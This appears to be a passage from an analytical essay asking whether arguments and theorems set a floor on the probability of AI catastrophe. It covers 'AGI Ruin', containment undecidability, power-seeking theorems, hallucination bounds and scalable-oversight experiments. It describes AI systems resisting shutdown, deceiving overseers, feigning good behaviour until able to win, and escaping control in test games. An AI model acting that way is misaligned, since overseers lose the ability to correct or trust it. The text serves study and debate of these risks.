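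The prediction that an ice cube will melt in hot water rests on a real lower bound. Melting 20 g of ice takes about 6,700 joules, and 300 g of water at 80 °C gives up that much by cooling about 5 °C. The prediction would hold despite large errors in any of these figures. Nobody has a quantity like heat that would allow a similar calculation for a conflict between people and an AI. Another common comparison is with chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong program without foreseeing its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, and a good player can beat the best program if the program starts with few enough pieces. The outcome depends on resources as well as skill, and an AI might start with very few resources.

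### What a superintelligence would want

The argument also needs a premise about goals. In this debate, an AI "wants" whatever its actions tend to bring about across many situations. Yudkowsky's attack scenario describes what a powerful system could do if it had no objection to killing everyone, so he needs separate reasons to expect that it wouldn't object.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that developers can reward only the behaviour they see, and many different goals produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people invented contraception once they had the ability. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI's goals would similarly diverge from what its developers intended as it grew more capable. Its abilities would not degrade in the same way, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions, which help correct them, but no similar feedback corrects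 an unintended goal. Staying switched on also helps achieve almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to resist being shut down.

He adds that developers must succeed on the "first critical try". They can learn from mistakes with weak systems, but a serious mistake with a system powerful enough to kill everyone would leave no one to correct it.

This table separates the favourable assumptions in "AGI Ruin" from the others.

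| Uncertain quantity | Assumption | Favourable to survival? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Any survivors at all | Very |
| Whether a safe design exists | Yes, and the ideas behind it may be simple | Very |
| What the AI can invent | Machines that engineers have already analysed | Yes, if the machines are possible |
| Whether people can isolate the AI | Not if it is powerful, because it can manipulate its operators | No |
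| How fast abilities grow | Sudden gains "seem likely" | A best guess |
| Whether the intended goals survive that growth | No | No |
| How many problems appear early enough to study | Around half appear only after AI systems start to deceive | A best guess |
| When rivals can build an equally dangerous system | Within two years of the leader | A best guess |

Yudkowsky sets a lenient standard for safety, since he would accept an AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also grants that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. Safe designs are therefore among the possibilities, but he excludes them because he does not expect anyone to find one in time. That forecast about researchers may be right, but it is not the most favourable plausible assumption.

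"AGI Ruin" also claims that some of its points are each enough to rule out whole categories of safety proposals. For instance, it argues that a plan fails if it assumes an AI will adopt exactly the goal it was trained on. An argument for a lower bound would have to rule out every plausible plan, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Objections and replies

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues that if everyone suddenly died, a transformative AI (TAI) would probably not survive for long, because today's computers depend on people to run power stations and replace broken parts. "AGI Ruin" replies that the AI would first build machinery that does not depend on human infrastructure. This makes the argument consistent but the attack much harder, because the AI now needs a technology that can replace the world's industry as well as one that can kill.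 Defenders say it could build ordinary robots instead, but that would take longer and give people more chances to notice.

Another objection is that a system can be very good at one task and bad at another. *The bullseye framework* gives the example of Bobby Fischer, whose belief in conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. Its author expects an AGI to have flaws, especially at tasks far from its original purpose, such as taking over the world. A reader replied that developers may well train AI systems in most of the skills a takeover requires, including strategic planning, cybersecurity and running large organisations. The reply is persuasive about ability, but training a system in these skills does not show that it would want to take over.

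How quickly AI would surpass people is a more serious point of disagreement. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* assumes that once an AI can do science, it will vastly outperform people immediately or very soon afterwards. Critics point out that in chess, Go, essay writing and programming, AI systems spent years between beginner and champion level. If systems of roughly human ability exist for several years before much stronger ones, people can study them and use them for safety work. One critic thought that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the argument accepted that "very soon" was an exaggeration and suggested "a handful of years", but doubted that people would use the time well.

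Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in 2022 that developers must get the first critical try right, but said they can still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky answers by analogy that a dragon strong enough to burn a city differs from a baby dragon in many ways at once, and its keepers will probably miss at least one that matters. His critics reply that changed conditions alone don't make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Someone has to show which change would defeat the safety measures. The best candidate is the AI becoming strong enough to win. An AI that was already hostile would have reason to behave well until then, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. But this assumes that the AI is hostile, which is the premise in dispute.

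Defenders of these arguments sometimes say that optimists are overconfident because they rely on a particular picture of how AI will develop. This is a good argument against building a superintelligence without strong evidence of safety, but it does not establish a minimum probability of catastrophe. The formula for flawed arguments from the collider debate also applies here. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 10% if it were, the reader's overall estimate comes to about 72%.

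### What the halting problem rules out

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for results that do not depend on guesses about an AI's goals. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) adapted Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

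Suppose a program, Harm(R, D), could always determine correctly whether running program R on data D will harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the world, and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so we could use Harm to determine whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist.

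Alfonseca and colleagues published the argument in a journal in 2021 and concluded that "total containment" is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it run. The theorem therefore concerns a checker that never wrongly stops a program or wrongly lets one run, whatever the program. As *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes, they prove their result only for arbitrary programs. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise explains that Turing's theorem does not rule out correct answers about some programs.

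A checker that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless will never let a harmful one through. It will also block some harmless programs, which is the usual drawback of a conservative bound. Alfonseca and colleagues object that proofs work only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a useful superintelligence would have to deal with the whole state of the world. They may be right that the checker would block too much, but this is a judgement about usefulness and not part of the theorem.

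Their own illustration shows how much can still be proved about particular programs despite the theorem. A busy beaver is a small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify them all. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states still lacked a proof that they would run for ever. By 2024 an online group of volunteers had settled the five-state case completely, with a computer-checked proof.

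The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* presented the result to the public as a limit on control in general. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replied that the argument "does not preclude practical work" on safety. One option is to design systems from the start to allow proofs about them. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (de Melo, 2024) recommends designs that are certain to halt.

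Real computers have limited memory, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to any one of them. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to address this limitation with a theorem about the class of all finite machines. He concludes that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably. A developer can still give up completeness and leave some safe systems uncertified. Neither theorem implies that any particular AI system is harmful or that harm is common, since a set of programs could be impossible to sort perfectly into safe and harmful even if only one in a trillion were harmful.

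### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Alexander Turner and his colleagues addressed the question of goals more directly in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which studied agents in simplified worlds with a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different scores to the four final states, and switching off gets the highest score in 6 of them. In the other 18, the optimal policy is to stay on. If staying on led to 99 final states instead of three, it would be optimal in 99% of the assignments.

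Turner and his colleagues proved a general version of this for worlds with suitable symmetries. They showed that under most reorderings of a reward function's scores, optimal policies tend to keep more options available. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with almost any goal would resist being shut down. But the result is about most reward functions, and a lower bound has to hold for the most favourable one. In the example, a developer who could choose the scores would pick one of the six orders in which the robot switches itself off.

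Yudkowsky could answer that nobody knows how to train a system to have the goal they choose. That may be true, but the theorem does not establish it, and training does not pick a goal by shuffling scores at random. The theorem also concerns agents that act optimally, which no existing AI system does. An agent can also keep its options open without harming anyone.

### A minimum rate of false statements

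Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on how often calibrated language models hallucinate, meaning produce plausible but false statements, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Their theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person ate for lunch on a particular day. A model is calibrated, roughly, if it produces statements about as often as similar statements occur in the kind of text it learned from.

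Several of their assumptions favour the model. The training text contains no false statements, and the model can have any design and unlimited computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text contains 100,000 facts of this kind and that 20,000 of them appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good puts the chance that the next fact in fresh text is new at about 20,000 ÷ 100,000, or 20%. A calibrated model must then produce facts it has never seen about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. In general:

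rate of hallucination ≥ share of facts seen only once − error in calibration − small correction terms.

A model whose calibration is off by 5 percentage points must therefore hallucinate at least about 15% of the time on such facts. The theorem sets no comparable minimum for facts that appear many times in training, or for arithmetic, where the model can learn a rule.

The bound depends on calibration. A model that only repeated its training text would never make a false statement in this setting, but it would be badly calibrated. In a follow-up, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues extended the analysis to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They rejected the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else.

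"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models continue to hallucinate partly because common tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess loses half a point on average, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know". The lower bound on hallucination still holds for calibrated models, but developers can escape it by changing how they train and test. A similar theorem about AI catastrophe would need a premise that developers could not remove, and nobody has found one.

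### The Compton constant

In May 2025 The Guardian reported that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark had calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats the figure and quotes his demand that companies calculate "the Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. Tegmark and his colleagues named it after the odds Compton supposedly gave for an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. They give those odds as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

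The model behind the proposal is in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The researchers had 15 language models play four games against one another, both as the overseer and as the system trying to get past it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to measure each model's skill at each role. An overseer rated d points below its opponent wins with probability:

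1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400)).

The researchers then fitted lines relating a model's skill at each game to its general ability, measured by its rating on a public leaderboard. They used these lines to estimate how well an overseer would do against a system whose general ability was rated 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
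| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimates allow oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage at a game when both sides are equally capable in general. Against a system 400 points more capable, it has an even chance of success. If the gap is split into two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Splitting it into three equal stages lowers the overall chance to 56%, because the smaller steps no longer make up for the extra chance of failure.

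Oversight fails about 90% of the time in Backdoor Code and Wargames, which may be where Tegmark's figure comes from. But the paper leaves the Compton constant for later work to estimate with more realistic games. A figure near 90% also depends heavily on the choice of a 400-point gap. In a game that favours neither side, where skill rises point for point with general ability, the formula gives a single overseer a 91% failure rate. With a gap of 200 points, the failure rate would be 76%.

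These are model estimates, not bounds. The 15 models' ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so a 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers observed. They told the models to deceive instead of training them to, and they tested only one stage of oversight at a time. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* itself describes the games as "relatively simple".

Some of the assumptions are also unfavourable, whereas a lower bound on risk needs favourable ones. The stronger model always tries to win, so the games measure how often oversight fails against a hostile system, not how likely the system is to be hostile. They also leave out other safeguards, such as cutting the system off from the internet. Even the most favourable of the four games gives a failure rate of 48%, but a judge who tossed a coin in Debate would fail 50% of the time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate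 Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is still no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production, so the failure rates describe a proposed safeguard rather than the ones companies rely on now.

"Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight" also considers what happens when people have to repeat the process. If each round has the same independent chance p of a permanent loss of control, the number of rounds until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is:

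ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − p).

This is about 69 rounds if p is 1%, fewer than 7 if p is 10%, and less than one if p is 90%. So even a small p would not be reassuring if people built a more powerful system every few months.
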